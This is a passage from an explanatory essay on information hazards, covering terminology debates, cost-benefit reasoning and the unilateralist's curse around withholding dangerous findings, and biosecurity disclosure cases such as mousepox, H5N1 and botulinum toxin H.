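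Will Bradshaw, who had been working on information hazards for some time, objected to Convergence Analysis's plan. Several people had already asked him how information hazards differed from memetic hazards, by which they meant information that harms the knower. He argued that if the group moved the term to another concept, everyone would have to learn and explain both meanings. He compared the result to the confusion between the Council of Europe, the Council of the European Union and the European Council, which are three different bodies. He thought reusing an old name for a new concept was worse than renaming an old one. He also doubted that anyone needed a special term for ideas that do harm whether or not they are true, since most people already know that falsehoods can be harmful.

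MichaelA partly conceded, and Bradshaw apologised for his tone. They also discussed "direct information hazard", Sandberg's term for information that directly harms the knower. Bradshaw thought this term was precise but not catchy, and that "memetic hazard" had the opposite problem. He would accept "cognitohazard" if most people preferred it and Convergence Analysis found another name for its own concept. Another commenter wanted to keep Bostrom's existing categories. One participant remarked that everyone who starts working on information hazards eventually invents a typology.

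Convergence Analysis drew on this exchange in its February 2020 explainer. The group warned against labelling all of biology an information hazard. It also objected to using the term only for information that harms the person who knows it, because the most worrying cases, such as instructions for a dangerous technology, mainly endanger other people. It suggested calling information that harms the knower a "knowledge hazard" or "direct information hazard".

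Neither suggestion seems to have become standard. By March 2026, Wikipedia's article on information hazards listed "infohazard" and "cognitohazard" as other names for the same concept and quoted Bostrom's definition. Eukaryote had introduced one of these words to separate the two meanings, but the article used it as another name for the broad one. Bradshaw was right that a new term can easily add to the confusion, though keeping "memetic hazard" would hardly have prevented it.

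### Exfohazards

The later word "exfohazard" refers to information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if others learn it. For example, a researcher might notice an easy way to make AI systems more powerful. Knowing it doesn't harm her, and she may need it for her work on safety, but she could do harm by telling a careless or hostile developer. "Exfohazard" is a short name for such information, useful to people who use "infohazard" only for information that harms the knower.

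Bostrom's definition already covered her case, and his categories of data and idea hazards describe much of it, so he did not need a separate word. The new term is useful mainly to people who have adopted the narrower meaning of the old one. By February 2024, users had added Thane Ruthenis's *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* to LessWrong's tag page. In 2025 they added a post about whether knowledge can hurt you, with "Infohazards (and Exfohazards)" in its title, as if the two were separate things.

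The distinction helps show when a warning is useful. If information harms only the person who learns it, a warning lets readers decide whether to take the risk. A warning doesn't protect against an exfohazard, because the people in danger are not the ones deciding whether to read the information. The warning may even attract readers who would misuse it.

### Spoilers, sweets and The Game

eukaryote's example of a cognitohazard was the discovery that Amazon will deliver a five-pound bag of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet, whenever one wants it. This was dangerous only to people who like them, such as eukaryote. Another example was The Game, in which players lose whenever they remember that they are playing. Telling someone "You just lost the game" makes the statement true.

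These jokes have some basis in Bostrom's paper, which includes spoilers and temptations. One commenter pointed out that it already had a category for the Swedish Fish. As eukaryote put it, "a papercut is still a kind of injury". The basilisk became a joke too. In 2015 the musician Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video. Three years later Elon Musk thought of the same pun, looked it up and found that she had already used it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes both events.

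Years of jokes did not stop people from using the term seriously. eukaryote could cite biosecurity researchers who used it in Bostrom's sense, and Conjecture and OpenAI later adopted it for their policies. Ridicule of the basilisk may have damaged LessWrong more than the word. LessWrong acknowledges that such a strange idea may drive away conventional computer scientists, though it may also attract people who like unorthodox ideas.

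The jokes might also make withholding information feel ordinary, and there is a little more evidence for that. In the 2020 discussion, a commenter recalled comparing one thing to something unpleasant and being told "hey, info hazard", a quick way to ask someone to stop talking. In October 2024 a LessWrong user borrowed the language of film spoilers, asking how to find other people who had come across the same potential infohazard "without spoiling it to the public".

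Keeping quiet about a film's ending is polite and does almost no harm, since anyone who wants to know can look it up. Withholding a research result may deprive others of something they need and can't get elsewhere, and someone used to avoiding spoilers might not stop to consider that harm. Still, these are anecdotes about conversation, and a person who is careful about spoilers may publish all her research.

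### How far the word has spread

Tags give a rough idea of how much the word has been used recently. LessWrong's tag page lists five posts from between July 2024 and February 2025, on subjects ranging from murder plots to self-censorship in discussions of AI risk. That is few for such a busy forum, but a tag only shows that somebody thought a post was relevant. The post's author may never have used the word, and many people who use it never tag anything.

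The basilisk has reached a much larger audience. In 2025 an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* alluded to it, and the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with it. These references show that the story is famous, but people can know it without having heard of information hazards.

None of these signs shows which meaning people have in mind. Citation counts for Bostrom's paper would be a better guide to academic interest, but they would leave out people who picked up the word from a forum, a story or a joke.

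## How people decide whether to withhold a dangerous finding

People deciding whether to withhold a dangerous finding have mostly compared the harm publication would make possible with the help it would give defenders and science. Bostrom's classification includes no rule for making this decision.

### The calculation and its terms

When someone publishes a dangerous finding, others learn it earlier than they otherwise would, since somebody would probably have discovered it in the end. The expected cost is therefore roughly the chance of misuse that publication adds each year, times the harm the misuse would do, times the number of years by which publication brings the knowledge forward. The benefit is whatever the finding adds to defence and to science over the same years. Publishing does more harm than good if

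*p* × *H* × *T* > *B* × *T*

where *p* is the added yearly chance of misuse, *H* is the harm, *T* is the number of years and *B* is the yearly benefit.

Suppose publishing a paper on a virus adds a one in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people. That is an expected 100 deaths a year. If the paper also helps doctors save 50 lives a year, publishing it does more harm than good. But if the added chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to ten a year, and publishing is the better choice. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack closely enough to tell these two cases apart.

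The delay, *T*, appears on both sides of the comparison, so a longer delay raises the stakes without changing the decision. This holds only if the costs and benefits both end when the knowledge would have come out anyway. A vaccine that exists only because of an early warning, for example, keeps saving lives after that date.

How much publishing a finding raises the chance of misuse depends on who the attackers are. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether attackers would discover the finding themselves or learn it from one another, whether they would understand the paper, and how much else they would need to use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

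The number of people in that zone is usually a matter of opinion. After researchers recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, critics argued that the published method removed obstacles to making smallpox. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded that making such a virus would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some attackers. Both assessments may be right, but neither provides a probability of misuse.

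To estimate how much delay withholding a finding would gain, researchers have to guess when others will publish it. Scientists often say that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because if every group expects the others to publish, none will hold back. Their rule is less useful to an author who knows that a rival's paper comes out next week, since withholding hers would gain almost no time.

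The harm is hardest to estimate in the worst cases, because there is little data on very rare disasters. Armstrong (2016) pointed out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that estimates therefore depend heavily on the model behind them, and that people reach very different answers.

How much publishing a finding helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the problem, how many more people would work on it, whether a good defence exists and how much that defence would cost to distribute. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. HIV still has no vaccine, so a paper on how to make a comparable virus might warn people without helping them protect themselves. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which building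 owners find useful. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned AI researchers against assuming that the habits of computer security would suit their field.

They counted only the effects on security. They added that a finding may still be worth publishing for its benefits to science, the economy or public oversight of research, even if it makes misuse easier on balance.

### A weapon design that would become known in ten years

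In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) assign numbers to a hypothetical case. They wrote the guidance for people fairly new to biosecurity, and Will Saunter adapted it for a pandemics course at the training organisation BlueDot Impact.

They imagine a new weapon design that represents 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. The design will become widely known in ten years even if nobody discloses it, leaving 20 years in which someone might use it. Disclosing it today would extend that period by half, to 30 years. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the 30-year risk of a global biological catastrophe, "which is a lot".

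Their arithmetic works if 5% is the probability that this design causes a catastrophe. At a constant yearly risk, 5% over 20 years becomes 7.5% over 30 years, or 7.4% with compounding. But they describe the 5% as a share of the total risk, which makes the increase much smaller. If the total risk over 30 years were 10%, the design's share would be half a percentage point, and disclosing the design now would add only a quarter of a point.

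The example also leaves out any benefit from disclosure. The table treats the 5% as a probability, keeps the risk at 0.25 percentage points a year while the design is public and nobody has a defence, and varies the other assumptions.

| Assumption | 30-year risk if withheld | 30-year risk if published now | Effect of publishing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 5% | 7.5% | +2.5 points |
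| Someone else would publish after one year | 7.25% | 7.5% | +0.25 points |
| Publishing now leads to a defence in year 10 that halves the yearly risk; otherwise there is none | 5% | 5% | None |
| Publishing now leads to a complete defence in year 15; otherwise there is none | 5% | 3.75% | −1.25 points |
| A complete defence takes eight years from publication, whenever that is | 2% | 2% | None |
| The same, but selected defenders start work privately now | 0% | 2% | +2 points |

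Publishing reduces the risk if it leads to a complete defence before year 20. But this comparison favours publication by assuming that nobody would have built the defence after the design came out in year 10. If people would respond just as fast whenever they learned of the design, they would face eight dangerous years either way, and publishing now would only make those years come sooner.

Telling a few defenders privately works best if none of them is an attacker. Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that very careful disclosure to people who could develop countermeasures is sometimes right. They still discourage small trusted groups from thinking up new threats together, because it is hard to know whom to trust. One of their examples is Aldrich Ames, who passed the CIA's vetting and spied for Moscow.

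They also doubt that knowing about a specific threat helps defenders much. A biological weakness is usually far harder to fix than a software flaw. The best responses may be measures that people should take anyway, such as cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly. If that is right, the rows with an early defence are mostly unrealistic. It is probably right for many threats but seems less convincing for a pathogen against which a particular drug or vaccine would work.

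The ten-year delay is no more certain than the rest. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, and that the biologist Thomas Huxley then found the idea extremely simple. An idea that looks obvious afterwards may have taken a long time to occur to anyone.

### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people know about a dangerous finding, and any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this makes release too likely, even if everyone means well.

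Suppose five people know about a finding that would be better kept secret. Each decides independently whether to release it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly choosing to. The chance that all five keep it secret is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With 20 people, that chance rises to 88%. This can happen even if nobody is biased towards release, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

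In the paper's model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the typical error is as large as the harm the action would cause, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four people wrongly goes ahead.

The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block release. Suppose the finding should be released, but all five people must agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance of wrongful suppression is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues call such cases "formally equivalent" to the original problem with the sign reversed, and count them as part of the curse. Their examples include vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and a giantess in Norse myth whose lone refusal to weep for the god Baldr kept him in the underworld. Under their proposed rule, the principle of conformity, people should be more reluctant both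 to act alone and to block alone.

The unilateralist's curse can cause too much secrecy as well as too little, so it isn't a general argument for withholding findings. When a biologist needs approval from her co-authors, university, funder and journal, any one of them can block publication, so each should be a little slower to object. Her field has both problems at once if a rival laboratory has the same result and no such reviewers, because the finding may come out even if her paper is blocked.

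The obvious remedy is to discuss the evidence with everyone else who could act, but when the dispute is about spreading information, the discussion may spread it. Someone who can't consult the others can imagine that they have all decided against release and ask whether she would still favour it. Groups can also let one member decide. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the tallest, to show that even an arbitrary choice would help. In the five-person example, letting one member decide reduces the chance of a wrong release from 41% to 10%, and a majority vote reduces it to about 1%. Both rules reduce wrongful suppression by the same amount.

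These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. Experts who trained together and read the same warnings may well make the same mistakes, and if all five always did, every rule would give 10%. It also matters who votes. Limiting the vote to people who could carry out the research leaves out anyone who judged it a bad idea early on and never learned how to do it, as well as the public, who would bear the consequences.

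Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with the same security clearance presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Modern scientists win prizes for originality, so they may need less encouragement to act alone. These explanations are plausible, but they provide no way to tell whether a particular field is now too bold or too timid.

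Armstrong accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. He wrote that someone who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage, because later trials exist to catch such problems. He thought the curse matters most for extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where nobody is likely to catch an individual's mistake. His examples included experiments on influenza viruses, whose defenders relied on review designed for ordinary research. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether recreating horsepox was another such case, in which one scientist in a hundred pursues work that ought to be left alone.

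### Lewis's case for caution

Gregory Lewis made a broader case in reply to an EA Forum post that favoured discussing risks and strategy in public while keeping dangerous technical details quiet. The post argued that so much dangerous information was already available, including the genomes of pandemic influenza viruses, that it would be difficult to make matters worse. It also argued that an amateur's idea would be obvious to the experts a hostile government could employ.

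Lewis answered that typical terrorists and criminals are not masterminds. They may miss a step that looks easy to a specialist and then learn it from something they read, so publishing it can be unsafe even if a sophisticated attacker would find it anyway. Lewis also doubted that anyone could neatly separate technical details from general ideas, because the hardest step may be realising that a certain kind of attack is possible.

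There is some evidence that public warnings can give attackers ideas. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The email supports Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard, but it is one man's account of why a programme began, and it doesn't show that the warnings brought the group closer to a working weapon.

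A participant in the exchange pointed out that this way of thinking could look arrogant, because it means assuming that an armchair futurist can think of a dozen ways to destroy the world while a rogue state's professional scientists search obscure forums for ideas. Lewis's point about unsophisticated attackers partly answers this objection. But attackers who lack the skill to think of an attack often lack the skill to carry it out, so his argument applies mainly to people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

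Lewis's other main argument was that disclosure is irreversible, whereas a secret can still be revealed later. This is a good reason to wait when people are unsure. It also distinguishes the two forms of the curse, since reviewers can lift a veto. A commenter replied that silence can be irreversible too. If an early warning had persuaded the designers of the programming language C to make it more secure, the world would not now depend on so much insecure code. The commenter couldn't immediately think of a similar case in biotechnology.

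Lewis advised people who discover a biosecurity risk to start by telling those who can reduce it. He argued that in most areas of biosecurity these people are few and known, so telling them directly achieves most of what publication would. This works well when the discoverer knows who can help, but a public warning may also reach someone with a solution whom nobody thought to ask.

### What secrecy does to judgement

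People who keep a secret also have to make good decisions about it. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quoted on the status that insiders gain from secrets, doubted that they could keep doing so for long. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Kantrowitz argued that when a democracy researches military technology openly in peacetime, it gains more than its enemies do.

Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons of prestige, politics or money to defend. In open science, critics attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. In a secret project they can't appeal to outside experts, so the side with more political power usually wins. A young outsider with a better idea is even less likely to be heard. Kantrowitz thought this did the most damage to ambitious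 projects, which depend on finding and correcting many mistakes.

Secrecy also lets officials hide waste and failure. According to Kantrowitz, others see that hiding them is effective and safe, and copy it, so the habit spreads through the organisation. This takes time, which is why he thought secrecy could work well in an emergency. The scientists who joined new wartime organisations in the 1940s brought the standards of open science with them.

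Kantrowitz admitted that researchers, including himself, are biased towards openness, and he accepted that a navy should hide its submarines. He wanted the government to fund small open research programmes separate from secret ones, and cited cryptography to show their value. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had objected that a handful of mathematicians working in public might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that even a small open programme could find things that large secret ones missed.

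Will Bradshaw, in *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, found the argument convincing on its face but noted that Kantrowitz gave few examples and sources. He was more suspicious of it because he leaned towards openness himself. A full account would also have to explain how private companies develop successful products in secret. Bradshaw also worried that the gains from secrecy are quick and visible while the damage is slow and hard for insiders to notice, so an organisation may keep its secrets long after they have stopped helping.

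In the comments, Lewis accepted that secrecy has these drawbacks but saw no sign that they steadily get worse. Defence contractors and the NSA had worked in secret without obviously becoming much worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. The NSA had probably also discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking codes, years before anyone published it. Bradshaw agreed that the main uncertainty was whether the drawbacks grow or stay roughly constant.

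Neither of them had much evidence on that. The NSA's early discovery weakens the claim that secret institutions always fall behind, but we can't tell from one success how many errors the agency failed to correct. Kantrowitz's argument is about large organisations that keep secrets for years, so it is a stronger argument against a permanent culture of secrecy than against leaving one protocol out of a paper.

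### When the reasons are secret too

If someone says that a subject is too dangerous to discuss, and that explaining why would be dangerous too, outsiders can't check the reasoning for mistakes.

Governments have often relied on the claim that others would agree with them if they knew what officials know. *Security Classification of Information* describes officials who make this claim while refusing to share the information, and warns that limiting debate in this way can damage a government's credibility.

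*Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a proposal by some people in biosecurity to stockpile powered respirators for an extreme pandemic. At $500 each, respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion and last only about five years. To justify the expense, advocates have to show that a pandemic could be too severe for ordinary protective equipment, which requires the detailed scenarios they avoid discussing. An official who hears the request without the reasons may sensibly refuse it, even if the reasons are good.

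The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, an organisation that advises donors, said the field could safely be more open about many subjects, but acknowledged that the question of what counts as an infohazard "may be infohazardous" itself. They also listed other obstacles to openness at Effective Giving, including lack of time and concern about publicity and donor relations. Outsiders can't easily tell whether secrecy is due to ordinary reasons like these or a real danger unless insiders say so.

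One way to check a decision made for secret reasons is to let other people see those reasons and review it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee should sign a form for every restriction. The form would state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether partial release would help, what level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. The committee would publish its members' names, the existence of the restriction and the basic reasons for it. If anyone contested the decision, a second committee would review it, and at least half of its members would be new to the case.

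This would make it harder to withhold something casually and forget about it. The proposal assumes that announcing a restriction won't defeat its purpose, which is reasonable for a dataset or a piece of code but less safe for a general idea, as Flerov showed when he inferred a bomb programme from missing papers. The second committee also helps only if its members don't make the same mistakes as the first.

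### Between silence and publication

Most options in between aim to make misuse less likely while keeping much of the benefit. The simplest is to publish less. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that AI researchers can release the basic insight, detailed results, code, data, a trained model or an easy-to-use tool, and that each helps different people. Leaving out the tool mainly hinders attackers with little skill, though others may later build one from the published idea.

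*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can manipulate AI search engines through public posts. The researchers released their measurements but withheld the templates for producing such posts. They argued that would-be manipulators could already buy the know-how from companies, while defenders needed the measurements to judge how serious the problem was. Readers can check for themselves whether companies sell these services. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports aggregate results and leaves out operational detail for similar reasons.

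Another approach is to give some people more information than others. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) proposes a registry of how fraudsters exploit people. Any authenticated researcher or defender could read descriptions of known attacks, because attackers already know them. Only vetted banks, police and support organisations could see profiles of vulnerable victims, because a profile that helps a charity find lonely people could also help a fraudster. This applies the calculation fairly directly, since access to each record depends on how much it would add to what attackers know.

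Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported a similar arrangement for accounts of how AI could cause harm. The general lessons would be public, and only trusted technical bodies would receive the detailed scenarios. Participants also suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks, because companies that fear being sued have their own reason to keep risks secret.

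Managed access gives vetted people the sensitive material itself, under conditions. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes it for newly created data that could help someone train a dangerous biological AI model. The US National Institutes of Health set a precedent by screening requests for human genetic data through committees that include its employees. The proposal covers new data because nobody can withdraw what is already public. It would not leave scientists to regulate themselves, since they may not be objective about research they oversee.

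*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which approved institutions can use sensitive AI research tools only through a monitored online service and lose access if they show dangerous intent. It also reports the main objection, that restricting access concentrates power and may slow the discovery of countermeasures. Whoever runs the service has a good deal of control over what others can study, and some of the researchers shut out might have found a defence.

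## How biosecurity researchers adopted the idea

Biologists already had their own terms for dangerous findings when Bostrom's reached them. The Fink report had described a "dual use dilemma", and officials later narrowed the phrase to "dual-use research of concern", meaning work that someone could misapply fairly directly to cause serious harm. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) argued that the narrower term had failed to identify which research needed extra scrutiny, and that people had largely ignored the subject until a dispute over bird flu.

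Two papers brought the newer term into scientific journals in the autumn of 2018. Esvelt, who works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published first, and Lewis and colleagues followed online in November. Their article appeared in an issue of *Risk Analysis* in 2019, so people cite it under both years. Both papers cite Bostrom, and four of the five people who wrote the second worked at his institute. The fifth, Gigi Gronvall, was at Johns Hopkins University. We can therefore trace how the idea passed from person to person in this field, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

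### Against a scale from open to secret

Lewis and colleagues objected to the usual way of debating dangerous research, which treats the only decision as how to balance the benefits of openness against those of secrecy. Biological information doesn't divide neatly into safe and hazardous. A discovery about how a common drug works could help someone make a germ resistant to it, while an alarming result may prompt others to build a defence. American policy at the time combined a list of worrying experiments with a list of worrying organisms, and it was easy to imagine dangerous work that the policy didn't cover.

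The right degree of openness also depends on who might use the information. A finding that a lone terrorist can't act on may still be dangerous if a hostile state learns it. An easy idea may be harmless to reveal to a state, which would think of it anyway, but dangerous to reveal to an amateur, who might not.

Openness and secrecy can both backfire. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that they thought such weapons useful and began a programme. Secrecy leaves well-meaning people ignorant of dangers they might cause by accident. Imposing secrecy late may be worst of all, because attackers learn from the public row which approach the experts fear.

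Lewis and colleagues recommended anticipating a hazard before anyone does the work, when there are still several ways to manage it. Besides their tests of what a finding adds and how hard it was to discover, they suggested asking whether it could substitute for something attackers lack, such as money or equipment. They also advised considering how future technology could change the risk, because a genome that is harmless to publish today may not be once people can cheaply build organisms from published sequences.

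They next recommended describing the most worrying scenarios to work out how much the information would help good and bad actors. Finally, they said scientists should disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. That might mean checking who gets access, or not pointing out how someone could misuse a result.

This adds to Bostrom's scheme, which barely covers the particular people who might receive the information. But Lewis and colleagues may still have been using the slider between secrecy and openness, since they ended by asking for more options "intermediate between complete transparency and opacity". They also didn't say how much help to bad actors would be too much.

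"Information Hazards in Biotechnology" tests its approach on three cases. The scientists and officials involved generally spoke of "dual-use research" rather than information hazards, so the cases show how the idea can explain past events but are not evidence that it influenced them.

### Mousepox

Working in Australia, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were looking for a way to limit mouse populations when their altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice.

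Two committees had approved the project. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had mentioned beforehand that the virus might suppress the immune system and kill the animals, though they thought this unlikely because earlier mice had been resistant. Neither the biosafety committee at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, nor the government's committee on genetic manipulation raised any concerns beyond routine containment.

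Once they had the result, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO contacted the government, which had no objection because the work did not violate the Biological Weapons Convention. But the treaty bans agents that have no peaceful justification, and has little bearing on what scientists should publish. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in full in February 2001.

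Ramshaw had mentioned the coming paper to *New Scientist* during an interview about something else, and the magazine prepared its own article, which Jackson thought sensationalised the work. The Federation of American Scientists describes heavy press coverage in January, which picked up again after the anthrax letters that autumn.

Scientists disagreed about whether publication did any good. Some said information on making smallpox more dangerous could only be a threat. Others credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, and with prompting work on drugs. Another group at the researchers' own institution argued that anyone could have predicted the result, so nobody should have done the experiment. If the result was that predictable, the paper revealed less than its critics feared, although the press coverage presumably reached people who would never have predicted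 it.

The case complicates the advice to anticipate hazards, because Jackson and Ramshaw did foresee the possible outcome and told the reviewers, but no action followed. Their foresight would have helped only if someone on the review committees had been responsible for considering misuse.

### H5N1 influenza

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately reported altered forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 seldom infects humans, but by 2018 it had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections. The US government had funded both projects.

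Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the government had created in 2004. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing the papers only without the key information needed to repeat the experiments. Certain authorised researchers would still see everything, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Lewis and colleagues write that the board advised against publication, which slightly overstates its advice.

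Nobody had a system for doing that. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), from a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that they agreed to publish the papers in full later and to extend a voluntary pause in the research. They objected to cutting the papers mainly because they thought legal complications would make it too difficult to quickly arrange for the full details to reach scientists who needed them. Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, told CIDRAP he was disappointed because he had hoped that shortened papers would come out fast and persuade governments to prepare better for influenza.

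In March 2012 the board changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). One reason was new evidence that knowing the mutations could help people monitor wild viruses, though the board did not elaborate, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. The National Institutes of Health accepted the advice in April. By then the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revision, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported. The Dutch government later gave him a licence, and both papers appeared in full that year.

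The months of argument kept nothing secret in the end, and they publicized which two papers the experts found frightening. But the argument did change the rules for later research. The day before the board reversed itself, the government began requiring its agencies to review work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October 2014 it suspended funding for some experiments of this kind.

Lewis and colleagues used the case to argue that if nature counts as a bad actor, both publishing the mutations and withholding them carry risks. Publishing could help a person who wants to start a pandemic, while withholding makes it harder to notice a wild virus acquiring the same changes. But they didn't estimate either risk, and the people who disagreed in 2012 would probably still disagree after reading the paper.

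### Botulinum toxin H

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health announced the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, which they had found in a sample from a sick baby. It was apparently resistant to existing antitoxins, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them leave out the genetic sequence. The toxin turned out to be less dangerous than Arnon had thought.

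The department told the press that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld, but admitted that they had not when NPR looked into it for *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). Arnon had met officials from several agencies in May 2012. One of them recalled no recommendation to withhold the sequence, and a senior health official later wrote to Arnon in support of publishing the findings. The officials did want a live sample of the bacterium, so that they could test the treatments in the national stockpile. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014.

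Other specialists also failed to get access. A German researcher who asked for the sequence said that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum. The researcher doubted that the sequence alone would help anyone make a weapon, and said that even part of it would have improved diagnostic tests. An American specialist wrote to the journal that nobody could evaluate the discovery without access to the materials. Arnon did not give NPR an interview. A scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, who described himself as a friend of Arnon, called the decision to withhold the sequence a judgement call and declined to say whether it was right.

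When the CDC could finally test the strain, the stockpiled antitoxin worked against it. GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reported the result that December. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the result, published the sequence the same month. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. In an interview with CIDRAP, the leader of the CDC's botulism laboratory guessed that the Californian team had used an older, weaker antitoxin.

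Lewis and colleagues concluded that too much caution about an information hazard can make it harder to assess the risk. That seems right, but Arnon withheld both the sequence and the live bacterium, and only the sequence is information. The officials who wanted to test the antitoxin were mainly waiting for the bacterium. Arnon could have sent the sample to the CDC in 2011 and still kept the sequence out of the journal. Officials might then have learned roughly two years earlier that the country already had a treatment.

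Keim made a similar distinction. He praised the journal for leaving out the sequence while still warning people, but he thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner and the sequence in confidence. He proposed giving such data to a neutral third party, or setting a date by which the owner must release it. One of the journal's reviewers had agreed that immediate release was too risky, but suggested that the authors wait a year or two, until a countermeasure existed, and then publish everything.

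### Esvelt and the case for reviewing plans

*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses the recreation of horsepox. Esvelt accepted that specialists learned little from it, since others had already assembled much larger genomes. He was concerned about the newspaper coverage. Few people would connect artificial yeast chromosomes with deadly viruses, but reporters covering horsepox explained the connection in detail. In Bostrom's terms this is mostly an attention hazard, although Esvelt used only the general term "information hazard".

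He blamed the problem on secrecy among scientists, who hide their plans so that rivals won't beat them to a result, which means nobody can warn them in time. If other experts had known about the horsepox project, they might have suggested assembling a virus of similar size with no deadly relative. He also suggested that the team could have reported how well horsepox worked as a vaccine without saying where the virus came from. That would have been safer, but readers could not have checked an important part of the work, and many scientists would object.

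He wanted some fields to try reviewing plans before experiments begin. His own group had consulted experts from several fields before describing gene drives, a way of spreading an engineered trait through a wild population. They agreed that the technology would be difficult to misuse because it spreads slowly and is easy to detect and reverse. He favoured completely open plans for that research because it would alter shared ecosystems. For building viruses that infect mammals, he preferred confidential review because the plan itself could be hazardous. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, published in the same journal on the same day, also called for stronger oversight before experiments. One of the team's justifications was that they had shown the synthesis was possible. The paper rejected this because anyone could use the same argument to justify creating a new pandemic risk to prove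 that it exists.

Esvelt's other remedy was to make the information less useful to attackers. Companies with about 80% of the market for made-to-order DNA screened customers' orders for dangerous sequences, but screening was voluntary and most companies did not do it. He proposed a shared system that would compare encrypted orders with an encrypted list, so that companies could protect their trade secrets and nobody could use the list to find dangerous sequences. A subsidy of about $500 million a year could make screened DNA cheaper than unscreened DNA, at a time when the United States was spending about $7 billion a year on biodefence.

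His most distinctive addition to Bostrom was about citations. A single link to a hazardous paper that is already public does almost no harm, but links from thousands of writers make the most dangerous details easy for anyone to find. He called this a tragedy of the commons and left the references out of his own paragraph on the subject. This precaution takes little effort, but it makes his claims in that paragraph harder to check, and the problem would grow if a whole field did the same.

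### A list of harms from secrecy

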